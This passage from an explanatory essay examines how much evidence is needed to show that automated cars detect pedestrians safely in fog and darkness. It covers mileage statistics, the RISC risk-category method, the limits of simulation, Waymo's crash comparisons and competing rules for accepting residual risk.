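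One death during the test raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Measuring the rate to within 20%, rather than setting an upper bound, takes about 8.8 billion miles. These figures cover all road deaths. Pedestrians account for less than a fifth of them in the United States, so proving the same for pedestrian deaths alone takes more than five times as many miles.

If 1% of a fleet's driving is in fog, the fleet covers only 2.75 million foggy miles in 275 million. It would have to drive 27.5 billion miles in total to collect 275 million in fog. The requirement would be lower if human drivers had a higher death rate in fog, because the car would have a lower standard to meet. If that rate were three times the usual one, the fleet would need 9.2 billion miles in total. A developer could also send cars into fog deliberately, but that would expose other people to the system before anyone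 had shown it to be safe.

Developers can get answers sooner by measuring events that happen more often. To support the taxi's limit of one late detection in 10,000 encounters, the developer needs about 30,000 encounters in poor visibility without a late detection. At one encounter per 1,000 miles, that takes 30 million miles of driving on the road. The developer can collect encounters faster from track tests and recordings, as long as those encounters resemble the ones on the road.

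The encounters also have to be independent. SMIRK's final test had 208,884 images, but those with pedestrians came from 1,848 scenarios that used just three pedestrian figures. The 25 tests of the complete system could not support a strict limit on the collision rate either. Even if they had been a random sample of real encounters and none had ended in a collision, the upper bound would be 11%.

### Checking the evidence by type of risk

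A large test set can still contain almost no fog or darkness. *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC* (Hüger, August 2026) proposes a way to reveal such gaps. Engineers divide the test images into risk categories, give each category a weight, and closely examine the images with the highest total weight. A category gets more weight if a missed detection would be more serious, the condition is more common, the condition makes detection harder, or people are more likely to trust the system too much. The final report must state which categories have too little evidence.

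Hüger, who works at Volkswagen's software company CARIAD, tried the method on 1,000 frames from a driving dataset, using a small detector called YOLOv8n. He used a language model to suggest categories and kept those that simple software could identify. The table compares 200 randomly selected frames with the 200 that had the highest totals.

| Risk category | Weight | All 1,000 frames | Random 200 | Highest-risk 200 |
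|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person close to a vehicle | 0.23 | 12.2% | 15.0% | 61.0% |
| Night or low light | 0.19 | 0.2% | 0% | 1.0% |
| Small or distant pedestrian | 0.15 | 24.9% | 23.5% | 83.0% |
| Glare | 0.11 | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Crowd | 0.08 | 2.6% | 2.0% | 12.5% |
| Motion blur | 0.05 | 10.0% | 9.5% | 10.5% |

In the random selection, 34.0% of the frames belonged to a risk category and contained a missed pedestrian, compared with 98.5% in the highest-risk selection. This difference arose mainly because the method selected frames from the categories it was designed to favour. Only 366 of the 1,000 frames belonged to any risk category, so a random selection would be expected to reach at most about 37% on this measure, however badly the detector performed. The detector missed a smaller share of the pedestrians in the highest-risk frames (87.3%) than in the random ones (95.5%).

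The prototype provides little evidence about how well the detector works in poor visibility. It selected both night frames in the dataset but none of the three glare frames, while the random selection included one glare frame. Even if the detector had found everyone in the two night frames, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate at night would be 78%.

The software also used the detector's own results to identify frames with small pedestrians, crowds or people close to vehicles. If the detector missed everyone in a frame, the software could not put that frame in any of these categories. Hüger acknowledges that the categories depend on the detector and that there were too few night and glare images. Human labels or another sensor would make the categories more reliable.

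The most useful part of RISC is its reporting rule. If a developer had to report that an impressive average included only two frames taken at night, they could hardly present it as evidence that perception is safe enough at night. The rule also shows where developers need to collect more evidence.

### Simulated fog as evidence

Engineers can use simulation to test thousands of encounters in fog without endangering anyone. They can also simulate a child running out closer to the car than would be ethical to test on a road.

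A simulator contains only what its makers put into it. SMIRK's roads hardly varied apart from moving clouds, so the detector had few opportunities to mistake anything else for a person. During development, the team had to add pictures of cylinders before the detector learned to tell people from simple shapes. The simulated radar also gave every pedestrian the same echo. Borg and colleagues cite their earlier work, in which very similar tests in two simulators produced considerably different results.

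Running more simulations does not reveal failures caused by conditions the simulator leaves out. Suppose a car misses one pedestrian in 100,000 in a simulator that leaves out low sun shining on a dirty camera. If that condition occurs in 1% of encounters on the road, and the car misses one in ten of those pedestrians, its overall miss rate on the road is about one in 1,000. That is a hundred times the simulated rate, and simulating another million encounters would not reveal the difference.

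Engineers can use simulated degradation in place of real degradation only after comparing the two. They could record a scene with a pedestrian dummy in clear air and again in real fog, add artificial fog to the clear recording, and check whether the detector misses the dummy in the same frames. Similar average results would not be enough, because the detector could still fail at different distances or on different clothing in real and artificial fog. The comparison matters because, in earlier research, training methods that helped a great deal in artificial fog tended to help less in real fog.

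Passing a test in simulation supports the safety case only for the effects the simulator is known to reproduce. A failure is more informative because it gives engineers a specific scene to reproduce on a track, and little is lost if the failure turns out to be unrealistic.

*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety case for SimLingo, a vision-language-action model that drives with a camera. The safety case concentrates on whether the car rejects dangerous instructions from a passenger. Its top claim is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe in the CARLA simulator, so a claim about real streets would need separate evidence.

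### Waymo's record against human drivers

Waymo has enough driverless mileage to compare its crashes with those of human drivers. Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published a peer-reviewed comparison in 2025 covering 56.7 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They found 92% fewer crashes with injured pedestrians than expected from human drivers over the same distance, and 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. Waymo's later figures, for 127 million miles to September 2025, show similar reductions.

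The figures for human drivers come from police crash records and estimates of traffic in the same areas. The researchers excluded motorways, adjusted for where Waymo drives in each city, and allowed for injury crashes missing from police records. They counted Waymo's crashes regardless of fault. These choices are sensible, but the size of the reduction depends partly on the estimate of unreported crashes.

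Insurance claims provide another check. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared claims from 25.3 million driverless miles with claims against human drivers. Waymo had nine property damage claims and two injury claims, while human drivers would have had about 78 and 26 over the same distance. A large safety benefit is more credible because two kinds of data agree. But Waymo employees co-wrote the insurance study, so it is not fully independent. Understanding AI's review of 78 serious Waymo crashes was independent but did not calculate how often human drivers would have crashed.

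None of this measures perception in fog. Kusano and colleagues divide crashes by type, such as those with pedestrians or cyclists, but not by visibility. As with Tesla's collision figures, a good average could therefore hide a problem in poor visibility. If only 2% of the pedestrians injured by human drivers were hit in fog, Waymo's cars could injure three times as many pedestrians in fog as human drivers do and still injure 92% fewer overall. Nothing suggests that Waymo's cars do injure more pedestrians in fog.

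The comparison also covers the complete service, including lidar, radar and Waymo's ability to keep cars off the road in bad weather, so it provides little evidence of how well cameras detect people in poor conditions. A service with a good average record can still repeat an error in one situation, as Waymo's cars did when they illegally passed school buses in Austin. And 127 million miles is less than half the distance in RAND's calculation, so even a record with no deaths could not yet show that the fatality rate matches that of human drivers.

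### Rival rules for accepting the remaining risk

One common rule is that an automated car should be safer than human drivers on average. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving adopted a version of this rule in 2017, calling for automated cars to cause less harm than human drivers do. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and David Groves of RAND argued that, under most of the assumptions they tested, allowing automated cars on the road when they are only slightly safer than human drivers would save more lives than waiting until the cars are nearly perfect.

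How strict the rule is depends on which human driver is used for comparison. An average that includes drunk and distracted drivers is easier to beat than a sober, careful driver. Lee and colleagues note a broader problem: developers often compare AI systems with existing systems or people that nobody ever formally certified. The new UN rules set a higher standard by requiring a car to drive at least as well as a competent human.

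Average safety can also improve while some people become less safe. Suppose human drivers would kill 80 adults and 20 children, while automated cars would kill 40 adults and 25 children. Total deaths would fall from 100 to 65, but five more children would die. These cars would fail a rule that no group may be worse off. Such a rule is relevant to perception because detectors miss children far more often than adults and perform much worse in the dark.

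It is harder to prove that a car meets this stricter rule, because every group needs its own evidence and people belong to many groups, such as children, road workers and wheelchair users. Suppose a developer tests 20 groups for which the car is exactly as safe as human drivers, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly indicating that the car is worse. The chance of at least one false warning is then 64%. Developers would have to choose the groups before looking at the results, based on known weaknesses of their sensors. Children, people in dark or reflective clothing, and pedestrians in fog would be obvious candidates.

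A third rule is to allow no avoidable deaths. UN Regulation 157 has a version of this rule for motorways, which requires that the system cause no reasonably foreseeable and preventable collisions. It can be hard to decide which collisions were preventable. According to Waymo, an attentive human driver would have hit the girl in Santa Monica harder, so compared with such a driver, the car could hardly have prevented the collision. But by the earlier estimate, a car approaching at 15 mph instead of 17 would have stopped in time.

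This rule would stop all driving if taken literally, because a slow enough car can avoid almost any collision. A workable version requires every precaution unless its cost is grossly out of proportion to the harm it prevents. This is the "as low as reasonably practicable" standard in British safety law. It can apply even to a car that is already safer than human drivers. If a cheap radar would have detected a child whom the camera missed in fog, leaving it out would be hard to defend, however good the car's average record. A developer can also apply this test before its fleet has driven at all.
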